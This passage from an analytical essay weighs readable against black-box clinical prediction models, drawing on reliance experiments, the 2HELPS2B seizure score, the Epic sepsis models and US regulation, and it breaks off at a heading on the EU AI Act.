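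Clinicians might do better than the online participants in these experiments. A nurse using the seizure score 2HELPS2B knows far more about patients than most participants knew about Manhattan property, and has more at stake than a $2.50 payment. Still, the experiments give us reason not to assume that staff on a busy shift will catch a model's errors just because they can read the model.

Readability did help the researchers themselves, who designed the misleading apartments by reading the coefficients and seeing that the formula would overvalue extra bathrooms. Their task was closer to that of the inspectors in Münster, who spent four hours with a model before anyone used it. Reading the coefficients can help a lot in finding a model's weak points, but it may distract someone who has to decide one case after another.

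### Studies of explained black boxes

Few experiments with clinicians involve a readable model. In a thesis at the University of Pavia, Orlowska asked clinicians about three tools for deciding whether to admit covid-19 patients to hospital. One was a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that is readable by design. The other two, SHAP and a small decision tree, explained individual predictions after they were made. Clinicians followed the predictions 86% of the time, although only half were correct. If both percentages refer to the same cases, clinicians rejected 14 predictions in every 100, so they accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. The 86% is an overall figure, so it doesn't show whether clinicians over-relied on the readable network more or less than on the other two tools.

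Most other studies test only explanations, so their evidence about constraints is indirect. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. The advice was simulated, so there was no real model to inspect. Five specialists had scored each drug for each patient as 0, 0.5 or 1. Without advice, the clinicians' choices scored an average of 0.357. The table shows their scores with advice.

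| Explanation shown with the advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo ("based on patients' ICD-9 codes", which are diagnosis codes) | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules written by specialists | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Correct advice did not help significantly, whichever explanation came with it. Wrong advice did harm, but among the individual explanation types, the drop was significant only with the feature-based explanation, from 0.357 to 0.262. This is not good evidence that the list of features made the wrong advice more persuasive. The confidence interval for 0.262 (0.214 to 0.310) overlaps so much with the one for wrong advice without an explanation (0.250 to 0.345) that the extra harm could be due to chance.

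An explanation can also fail because it lists only what the model used. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, studied a random forest that recommends whether to admit cancer patients who have covid-19. The model considers only how severe the covid-19 is, so it can wrongly recommend discharge for a patient with a dangerous complication of chemotherapy. Two of the study's ten invented cases were such patients. For the first, the 23 health professionals saw only the model's score, and 15 (65%) followed the wrong advice. For the second, they also saw SHAP contributions and a plot of earlier patients, and 11 (48%) followed the wrong advice.

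The explanation may have helped, but these were different patients, and every participant saw them in the same order. Wysocki and colleagues found no significant change in trust, satisfaction or understanding. With the explanation, 26% of participants considered the model more helpful for making safe decisions and 26% considered it less helpful. A readable score that left out the complications of chemotherapy would have the same weakness, though a doctor who knew all its items could at least notice the omission.

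More recent results are mixed too. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and lay people judged images of skin lesions with AI help. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, the clinicians did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation. Participants relied on the AI more if they saw an explanation before making their own assessment. This fits the third apartment experiment, in which making an estimate first seemed to protect people from the model's errors.

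*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies that each had at least 30 participants. Thirteen of them measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that performance got worse. Four studies found that explanations increased trust in the AI or similar attitudes, three found a decrease and three found no effect. In two of the studies, explanations lowered clinicians' trust when the advice was wrong, as they should. But in three others, explanations led clinicians to accept wrong advice more often.

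This review provides little evidence about risk scores and additive models. Of the 45 studies, 29 used images or video, and only two used traditional machine learning. Only two took place in real clinical settings.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, reports more positive results. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments, and diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies. However, some of these comparisons introduced the AI and its explanations together. In one, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when clinicians used an AI with explanations, but the predictions alone might have produced much of that gain.

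### Why a trust rating isn't enough

Researchers ask clinicians whether they trust a model much more often than they observe whether clinicians rely on it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 studies that measured trust and two that measured reliance. Of the 57 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 28 reported more trust, confidence or willingness to adopt a system, and 11 reported a positive change in what clinicians did.

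Clinicians' trust ratings seem to be a weak guide to their behaviour. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites an experiment with 223 dermatologists in which stated trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in reliance. In the antidepressant study, clinicians who knew more about machine learning rated the advice as more useful, yet those who were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who weren't familiar with it at all.

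So the neurologists' higher ratings don't show that they would follow the constrained rules when they were right and overrule them when they were wrong. Constraints might even make wrong rules harder to overrule. When a model treats a danger sign as protective, the doctor has a reason to doubt it. A constraint removes that fault, but the remaining errors come with reasons that sound medically correct. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) distinguishes an explanation that is faithful to the model from one that is aligned with the reader's prior knowledge. A constrained model makes it easier for an explanation to be both, although the prediction may still be wrong.

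Researchers could test this by giving clinicians constrained and unconstrained models that make the same number of errors, then counting how many of each model's errors the clinicians catch. Neither Pazzani and colleagues nor Vallon and colleagues ran such a test.

### What clinicians ask for

Interviews with clinicians suggest that a model's form is only one of their concerns, and often not the main one. Thai (2026) reports 27 interviews with nurses and doctors at Singapore General Hospital about CARES-ML, a model the hospital has used routinely since 2023 to predict death within 30 days of surgery and intensive care stays of more than 24 hours.

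The staff complained that they couldn't see what went into the model. But they were also troubled by the lack of evidence that it improved patients' outcomes, and they often didn't know what to do with a prediction. They thought it could help with ambiguous cases but added little in routine ones, where they learned nothing new from a generic risk level. Some of the difficulty came from how the hospital was organised, since it wasn't clear whose job it was to act on the result, and professional hierarchy made people less likely to take responsibility for it. An additive model or a short score would deal with the complaint about opaque inputs, but a nurse still wouldn't know whom to call about a high-risk patient.

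Developers may overestimate how much explanation clinicians want. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a long-running hospital project whose team had assumed that clinicians would need methods such as SHAP, but the clinicians were satisfied with a clear graph of the predictions. A member of the team concluded that "just the output" had convinced them, not any method for explaining it. This is reassuring only if the predictions are reliable. The clinicians had mostly agreed with the predictions they saw, and the team wondered what would happen in a real disagreement.

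Clinicians seem to want explanations most when they disagree with a model. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, participants wanted to know why the system had flagged a patient as high risk, mostly when its prediction differed from their own judgement. They expected to trust it gradually, as they used it alongside their usual practice and saw whether it matched their clinical reasoning. Clinicians might trust a model sooner if it were constrained to follow that reasoning, whether or not its predictions were better.

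Mingels (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance measures. The clinicians were less interested in technical transparency than in guidance they could act on, such as how to use a result within their existing work. They largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, but said they got little legal or organisational support when a system was uncertain or made a mistake.

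## What has happened when constrained models were used in hospitals?

The nurses and doctors in Singapore wanted evidence that their model improved patients' outcomes. For both constrained and unconstrained models, researchers have collected much more evidence about how well the models predict than about whether they improve outcomes. The seizure score 2HELPS2B is one of the few constrained models that can be followed from development into everyday use.

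### Testing the seizure score on new patients

*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) tested the score on 2,111 adults who were not in the original data. The patients came from five centres in the United States and one in Brussels, and each had at least 12 hours of EEG monitoring between 2012 and 2019. The AUC was 0.804, compared with 0.819 in the original study, and the average calibration error was 4.0%, compared with 2.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant. As in the original data, 34% of patients with 2 points had a seizure, more than the published risk of 27%.

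Hospitals have too few machines and specialists to monitor everyone for days, so the researchers also asked whether they could use the first hour of EEG to decide how long to continue. They left out patients who had a seizure during that hour, who needed longer monitoring anyway, and calculated the score for the other 1,501. Two of the centres had recorded the exact time of each patient's first seizure. The researchers used those times to work out how long to monitor each group before the risk of a later seizure, up to 72 hours, fell below 5%.

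| Score after one hour | Patients | Had a later seizure | Recommended monitoring | Missed-seizure rate | Monitoring needed for a rate below 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 594 | 3.1% | 1 hour | 3.1% | 3.3 hours |
| 1 | 597 | 12.0% | 12 hours | 4.0% | 29 hours |
| 2 or more | 310 | 26.6% | At least 24 hours | 3.1% | 30.3 hours |

The paper's "false negative rate" is the share of all patients in a group whose seizures the schedule misses, whereas the term usually means the share of real cases that a test misses. For patients with a score of 0, monitoring stops after the first hour, so the schedule misses every later seizure, but only 3.1% of these patients have one. Among patients with a score of 1, the schedule misses seizures in 4.0%, which is about a third of those who have a later seizure. If these rates hold for all 1,501 patients, the schedule misses seizures in roughly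 50 of the about 170 patients who had one after the first hour. Extending monitoring to 24 hours when a patient's score rises from 1 to 2 or more reduces this number somewhat.

Struck and colleagues used old records to work out what would have happened if monitoring had stopped early; they did not stop anyone's monitoring early. They assumed that any finding not mentioned in a report was absent. They could include only patients whose doctors had already ordered long monitoring, and these patients may differ from those a hospital would screen using the score. Several of the researchers had helped build the score.

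### Shorter monitoring in Texas

On 1 January 2025, the University of Texas Medical Branch added a template to its electronic records that puts the score, the seizure risk and a recommended monitoring time into each EEG report. In *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared 51 patients from the two months before the change with 101 from the four months after it, across three campuses. They aimed to cut monitoring time for low-risk patients by 30% and reported a fall of 22.5%.

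That figure matches the fall from 28 hours in December, the highest monthly average, to 21.7 hours in February, the lowest. With all months included, the average fell from about 27.0 hours in the earlier period to 22.6 in the later one, or 16%. But patients in the later period tended to have higher scores, and patients with higher scores need longer monitoring. With the same mix of scores in both periods, the fall is about 20%.

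| Score | Average before | Average after | Recommended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 22.4 hours | 16.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 1 | 27.6 hours | 22 hours | 12 hours |
| 2 | 30.8 hours | 26 hours | 24 hours |

Doctors shortened monitoring but didn't follow the schedule closely. Patients with a score of 0 still had 16 hours of EEG instead of the scheduled one. Most of the low-risk patients whom doctors monitored for more than a day were in intensive care with brain injury after a cardiac arrest. Doctors may have been using the EEG to judge these patients' chances of recovery, which the score doesn't cover.

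None of the 101 low-risk patients had a seizure during monitoring, and their records mention none during the rest of their stay. This is surprisingly good, because the published risks imply that about 17 of them should have had a seizure. Valaparla and colleagues count a score of 2 as low risk, although the validation study put it in the high-risk group, and 38 of the 101 patients had that score. All 18 adults who had seizures in this period scored above 2, and every patient who scored above 2 had a seizure. This would give the score an AUC of 1, compared with about 0.80 elsewhere. One possible explanation is that a specialist who has seen a seizure on a recording is more likely to notice and score the abnormal patterns around it.

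This before-and-after study can show that monitoring became shorter after the template arrived, but not that the template was the reason. The hospital also taught its specialists about the score and sent them reminders, and the "before" period was only November and December. Staff, patients or the demand for machines may also have changed. Data from a similar hospital without the template would have given some idea of what would have happened anyway.

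The study is also too small to establish that shorter monitoring is safe. Even with no seizures among 101 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Most of the relevant seizures have no outward signs, so one that occurred after a technician removed the electrodes would probably go unnoticed.

An earlier project at the University of North Carolina illustrates the concern. *Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU* (Whalen, Aseem and colleagues, 2022) studied 235 patients before and after the intensive care doctor and the EEG specialist began to discuss the score every day. Monitoring became shorter in every risk group. The share of patients with a detected seizure didn't change in the low and moderate groups, but it fell markedly in the high-risk group. With only about 30 high-risk patients in the whole study, the researchers couldn't tell whether those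 patients had fewer seizures or the shorter monitoring missed some.

### Money and lives saved

The largest claims for the score come from *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*, an undated Duke University press release by Kingery. It says that after a year of use at the University of Wisconsin and Massachusetts General Hospital, monitoring time per patient had fallen by 63.6% and the hospitals had saved $6.1 million. That reduction would let the same equipment serve 1/0.364 = 2.7 times as many patients, which agrees with the release's "nearly three times". The release doesn't describe the comparison behind these results, and the reduction is far larger than the one in Texas.

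The release's other financial figure, $54 million a year, is a projection that assumes every American hospital uses the score. The claim about lives is based on a quotation from Brandon Westover, one of the score's developers, who says the score helps doctors monitor people whose seizures would otherwise go unnoticed. That is plausible, since doctors can take a machine that one patient no longer needs and use it to detect another patient's seizures. But the release gives no figures for deaths or disability, and the studies in Texas and North Carolina did not test whether patients recovered better.

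It is also unclear how much the score's whole-number form contributed. A specialist can work out the score while reading the EEG, so a hospital can start using it without installing a model. But in both projects the staff also received advice on when to stop, and a black-box model could have provided similar advice.

### A simple formula that failed

A simple form guarantees little about a model, as a much more widely used example shows. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, released a penalised logistic regression model to predict sepsis in hospital patients. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

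*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It also missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

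Much of the gap came from the outcome Epic chose. The company identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It also set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said this trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. He added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that his team considered its definition of sepsis imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

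Including antibiotics among the model's inputs made the timing problem worse. For example, a doctor might suspect sepsis at noon and order antibiotics, and the patient's score might rise at 12:15. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 2 p.m., the model seems to have given almost two hours' warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis before the score rose. The Michigan team therefore removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

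A direction constraint would not have prevented this. Patients who receive antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis, so a positive coefficient for antibiotics agrees with medical knowledge and satisfies the constraint. A doctor who read the formula might still have asked why an early warning model included antibiotic orders. But the formula was proprietary, which makes it a black box under Rudin's definition, however simple it is. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports the researchers' concern that companies keep documents about their models' performance confidential. Publishing the coefficients would have exposed only part of the problem, because they don't show how the model's builders defined the outcome.

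Performance also varied between hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65. In one network of nine hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people.

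Not all of Epic's models fell far short of the company's figures. Patel and colleagues found that Epic's model for predicting patients' deterioration had an average AUC of 0.79 in outside studies, almost the same as the company's 0.80. Epic's end-of-life model averaged 0.76 in outside studies but 0.89 in the company's own.

### The more complex replacement

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). In the table, the alert threshold is the score at which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases.

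| | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form | Penalised logistic regression | Gradient-boosted trees |
| AUC at the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The complex model did better at every site, but its complexity may not be the main reason. Epic also changed the outcome to a clinical definition of sepsis, addressed earlier criticisms of its method, and allowed local training. A logistic regression with the same improvements might have removed much of the difference, but the study didn't test one.

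The second version's results may also somewhat overstate its performance. Its alerts were live during the study and may have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers used those orders to define sepsis cases, along with other criteria. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely, because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels. They also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because these patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and did not yet have the blood count that the model needs for a reliable prediction.

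Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group, to avoid the effect of live alerts. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. For the definition on which the hospital group had trained the model, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a common step when doctors suspect sepsis. So some of the newer model's apparent accuracy may also come from patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis.

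False alarms remain common too. To catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours, staff at the four health systems would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

### Did patients do better?

AUC doesn't show whether an alert helps patients, because that depends on what staff do next. In 2019, Tarabichi and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the first Epic model in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland. Doctors and pharmacists received alerts for half the patients. Those patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. So the model seems to have helped patients in Cleveland, where a pharmacist was ready to act on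 its alerts, even though its accuracy was poor in Michigan.

More elaborate sepsis systems have been studied for their effect on deaths, though not in randomised trials. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a machine-learning system, at five hospitals. Among patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for differences between patients. But clinicians may confirm alerts faster when the sepsis is obvious or the ward is well staffed, and the adjustment may not account for this. Boussina and colleagues (2024) studied COMPOSER, a deep-learning model, in two emergency departments in San Diego. Mortality among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after the departments introduced it. This was a before-and-after study, so it has the same weakness as the one in Texas.

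These results show that a model doesn't have to be readable to be useful in a hospital. They don't show that complex models help patients more than simple ones, because the systems also differ in their alerts, staff and patients. None of the hospital studies described here randomly assigned patients to constrained and unconstrained versions of the same model, which would isolate the effect of the constraint. Such a trial could give some wards a boosted model with direction constraints and others the same model without them, with alerts equally frequent in both groups. It would probably have to be very large, because the two versions would make similar predictions for most patients.

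### Other hospitals and later years

A model that works when a hospital adopts it can become less accurate as treatments, tests and patients change. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients receive antibiotics and 50 of those 100 have sepsis, so a model learns a risk of 50% for patients on antibiotics. The hospital then encourages doctors to treat suspected infections earlier, and 200 of every 1,000 patients receive antibiotics, but still only 50 of them have sepsis. Their real risk is now 25%, but the model still predicts 50%. The model would still satisfy a rule that antibiotics may never lower the predicted risk. Such rules might still help if a change in practice made it harmful for a model to have learned an effect in the wrong direction, but in the bladder cancer study the constrained and unconstrained models did equally well at new sites.

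Local differences cause similar problems. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. The model's AUC tended to be higher where more patients already had sepsis in the emergency department, so some of its variation reflects how hard the cases were to predict.

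Retraining on local records can correct some of these differences, and a complex model's performance doesn't necessarily decline quickly. Mass General Brigham trained the second Epic model on records from early 2023. Dutta and colleagues tracked its performance weekly from March to August 2024 and detected no decline. But six months is a short period, and the model's alerts were switched off, so it couldn't change the care that its predictions depended on.

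The seizure score has kept its accuracy fairly well without retraining. The validation study covered six centres, and Hsiao and colleagues tested the score in Taiwan on routine EEGs, most of which lasted only 20 to 30 minutes. Of the patients who scored 1, 12% had a seizure within 24 hours, as did all five who scored 4 or more. The published risk for a score of 1 is also 12%, but over a longer period. Simplicity alone can't explain why the score stayed accurate, because the first Epic model was also a simple formula with fixed coefficients and it did poorly at many hospitals.

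A more likely explanation is that the two models use different kinds of inputs. Five of the seizure score's six items are patterns on an EEG trace. Specialists identify them using standard terms, which Struck and colleagues say different readers apply consistently, and the seizures themselves are visible on the same trace. The first Epic model relied on antibiotic orders and billing codes, which depend on the habits of doctors and coders at each hospital. Developers can choose stable inputs for a black-box model too. To find out whether constraints themselves slow the decline in a model's performance, researchers would have to freeze constrained and unconstrained versions of the same model and follow both through a real change in treatment.

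## Should structure be required, or is proof of performance enough?

No hospital trial has isolated the effect of a constraint, so the dispute over whether to require one rests mostly on argument. Some computer scientists, above all Rudin, want to forbid black boxes wherever a readable model performs as well. Several philosophers and physicians reply that a model has to pass good tests but nobody needs to understand how it works.

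### The case for a requirement

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. She also offers a milder rule that would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem.

She has other reasons besides her complaint that post hoc explanations misstate the model. Much of her evidence comes from COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, and typing errors have sometimes changed bail decisions. Two people with identical histories can therefore receive different decisions, and a defendant who can't redo the calculation is unlikely to find the mistake.

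Secrecy also makes accusations of bias hard to settle. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS's scores, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks this may be wrong, because COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Outsiders can't check who is right, whereas critics of the kidney equation could attack its multiplier for Black patients directly because it was printed in the formula.

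Users can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Doctors were in a similar position with the covid-19 admission model that didn't account for complications of chemotherapy.

She wants a requirement because she doesn't expect the market to solve the problem. Three if–then rules, based on little more than age and past offences, predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS does. But a company that charges for each prediction can't make much money from rules that anyone can apply in their head.

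How Rudin's rule applies depends largely on what "equally well" means. The evidence on accuracy is more mixed than her statement that she has never met a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. Her rule would forbid boosted trees for the pneumonia data, where an additive model did at least as well, and permit them for whole health records, where a boosted model with millions of features performed best in every setting. For the EEG comparison, someone would have to decide whether the six-item score's gap of 0.02 in AUC is small enough to count as equal performance.

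Someone would also have to look for a readable model, and a vendor selling a black box has little reason to look hard. The vendor could just round the coefficients of a regression, which produced much weaker seizure scores than a proper search did, and truthfully report that the readable model did worse than the black box.

Rudin's rule doesn't require medical knowledge in the model either. A boosted model with a monotonic constraint on cancer stage is still a black box. The rule would therefore forbid it if a readable model performed as well, even if the readable model treated a higher stage as protective.

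### The case for tests

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium for bipolar disorder for about as long, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Both drugs were justified by evidence that patients got better. London adds that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible explanation supports a decision less strongly than a good test does.

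The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested a plausible theory that failed. Patients with many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors reasoned that drugs which suppress those beats would save lives. But two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased deaths. In the results published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients taking either drug had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

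*Believing in black boxes* (McCoy et al., 2022) makes a similar argument from evidence-based medicine, which ranks trial results above reasoning about mechanisms. By that standard, a black box that has done well in a trial has better support than a readable formula that nobody has tested on patients.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask what entitles a doctor to believe a model's output at all. Their answer, which they call computational reliabilism, is that the belief is justified if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four sources of evidence for this:

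- verification and validation of the program
- robustness analysis, which checks whether results hold up when conditions vary
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge.

They think a doctor may be justified in believing a reliable model's risk estimate and still have ethical reasons not to act on it.

Rudin asks only for an understanding of how a model works, not of how the world works, so the comparison with drugs doesn't refute her argument. The Mayo formula is completely readable, yet it doesn't explain why nodules in the upper lobe are more often cancerous. Similarly, doctors didn't know how aspirin relieved pain, but they did know what was in the tablet. With a proprietary black box, they can't see what the model contains.

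London's warning about theories applies to direction constraints, since each one builds a medical belief into the model. The belief about Black patients' muscle mass would have counted as medical knowledge in 1999. A legal duty to constrain models according to current medical opinion would make such mistakes harder to remove.

Models also differ from drugs in that their inputs depend on how local staff record and treat illness, whereas a drug has the same composition in every hospital. Epic's first sepsis model did much better in some hospitals than in others, even within one network, so a good result in one hospital was weak evidence that the model would work in another. Few models have been tested in a randomised trial like MetroHealth's. Applying the drug standard would keep most current models out of use, including most of the readable ones.

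### Shared distrust of explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, side with the testers but share Rudin's low opinion of post hoc explanation. One of their examples is heat maps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that influenced a program's diagnosis. The bright area may contain a patch of infected lung along with several other things, and the map doesn't show which mattered. Doctors tend to assume that the program responded to whatever they would have noticed themselves. Rudin also objects to these maps, and shows a photograph of a dog for which the maps explaining "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look much the same.

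Neither Rudin nor Ghassemi and colleagues think a hospital can justify using a black box by attaching an explanation to each prediction. Rudin would replace the model, while Ghassemi and colleagues would keep it if it passed rigorous validation, and they think explanations mainly help developers and auditors look for faults in a model as a whole.

The apartment experiments partly support both views, because seeing the formula distracted the people who used it but helped the researchers find its weak point. If readability is worth requiring, it is mostly because it helps people examine a model before anyone uses it.

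### One rare danger

Critics of testing say that validation can miss a pattern that endangers a few patients because it averages over all of them, and critics of readability say that people inspecting a model can miss the pattern too. An invented version of the pneumonia problem shows that both are right.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to decide which pneumonia patients can go home. Of every 10,000 patients, 50 are pregnant. Doctors treated pregnant patients intensively in the past, and only 2% died, so the model learns from their records to predict a 2% risk of death, even though 12% would die if sent home.

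Validating the model on more records from the same hospital reveals no problem. The model predicts one death among the 50, and about one occurs, so it looks well calibrated even if somebody checks pregnant patients separately. London has a good reply, which is that regulators should limit a model to the task on which it has been tested. These records test predictions of death under usual care, and the right test of decisions to send patients home is a trial.

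But the trial would probably miss the problem too. If the hospital randomly assigns 5,000 patients to the model and 5,000 to ordinary judgement, the model's group includes about 25 pregnant women. If they are sent home, about 3 of them die instead of 0.5. With a death rate of around 10%, each group has about 500 deaths, and chance alone can easily make the totals differ by 30, so nobody would notice 2.5 extra deaths. The model might save lives overall and pass the trial while harming these women.

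A doctor reading an additive model with a term for pregnancy would see at once that the term lowers the predicted risk, and would ask why. This advantage disappears if the records don't include pregnancy, because the effect then shows up in other terms, such as prescriptions for folic acid or the part of the age curve between 20 and 40. Fifty patients in 10,000 would barely change that curve. Readers of the real pneumonia regression noticed the asthma effect in the 1990s but missed the larger one for chest pain.

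The trial fails here because the group is small, while reading the model fails when the pattern has no recognisable name. Because these weaknesses differ, a hospital that does both will catch more than one that does either alone. Someone can do part of the reader's job on a black box by changing "not pregnant" to "pregnant" for each patient and seeing whether predicted risk falls, which is the direction test from the bladder cancer study. Durán and Jongsma could accept this as robustness analysis guided by expert knowledge, without requiring the model to take a particular form. A reader still has the advantage of possibly noticing a pattern that nobody thought to test.

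The case for requiring a check on known danger signs is therefore stronger than the case for requiring a particular structure. The check takes little effort, and nobody has to decide in advance whether to trust the medical belief or the data when they conflict.

### The FDA's test of independent review

None of the main American or European rules in force or adopted by early December 2026 requires a constrained structure or a direction test, and neither do the two best-known standards for prediction research, though some come closer than others.

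In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), final guidance that the Food and Drug Administration issued in January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions. The professional must also be able to "independently review the basis for such recommendations" (FDA, 2026), so that they are not intended to rely mainly on the software.

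This condition is the closest thing in American law to a preference for readable models. A nurse can see the basis of a six-item score by looking at the items. To meet the condition, according to the law firm Frier Levitt, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. But a vendor could write all of this about a model with thousands of trees. A doctor probably still couldn't review the basis of one patient's result, because knowing how someone built a model is different from knowing why it rates this patient as high risk.

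A readable form doesn't guarantee the exemption either. The National Law Review reports that, under the 2026 guidance, the exemption also depends on the urgency of the decision and the level of automation. A sepsis alert that requires action within minutes could fail to qualify even if its formula is short enough to fit on a card, because the doctor has no time to study it. The apartment experiments suggest this is sensible.

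Software that fails the test counts as a device, and its maker may have to show FDA that it is safe and effective. In 2024 the agency authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, a machine-learning tool that estimates the risk of sepsis, and it has authorised many deep-learning programs for medical images. So American device law gives vendors an incentive to make their software reviewable, but they can still seek authorisation if it isn't.

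### Labels for models in health records

A second American rule concerned disclosure. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record software. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) describes a criterion under which certified software has had to support "source attributes", which are facts about the decision tools it offers. Since January 2025, 31 of these attributes have applied to predictive tools such as a sepsis alert. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), they cover who built and funded the tool, its purpose and intended patients, its known risks, its training data, its validation and performance, and the plans for maintaining it. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools.

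Both duties are about to end. ONC finalised a deregulatory rule called HTI-5 in October 2026. According to GAO's notice to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, with a few amendments following on 1 January. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the final rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven. ONC had proposed removing 34, according to a February letter in which the California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. ONC therefore kept many requirements it had planned to drop, but it still dropped these two duties.

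ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination. The first point is probably true and fits the finding that clinicians in Singapore and the Netherlands cared more about what to do with a prediction than about its technical details. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters pointed out that the label's real readers are the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety. As Nonalgorithmic notes, many of the tools also fall outside FDA's device review, so only the discrimination rule still covers them. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in a purchase contract, though small hospitals have less bargaining power than large ones.

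The attributes never included the formula or the direction of any effect, so removing them does not affect constraints themselves. People who want proof of performance lose more, because hospitals could read on the label how a vendor had tested its model. A detailed enough description of the training data might have revealed that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes.

### The EU AI Act

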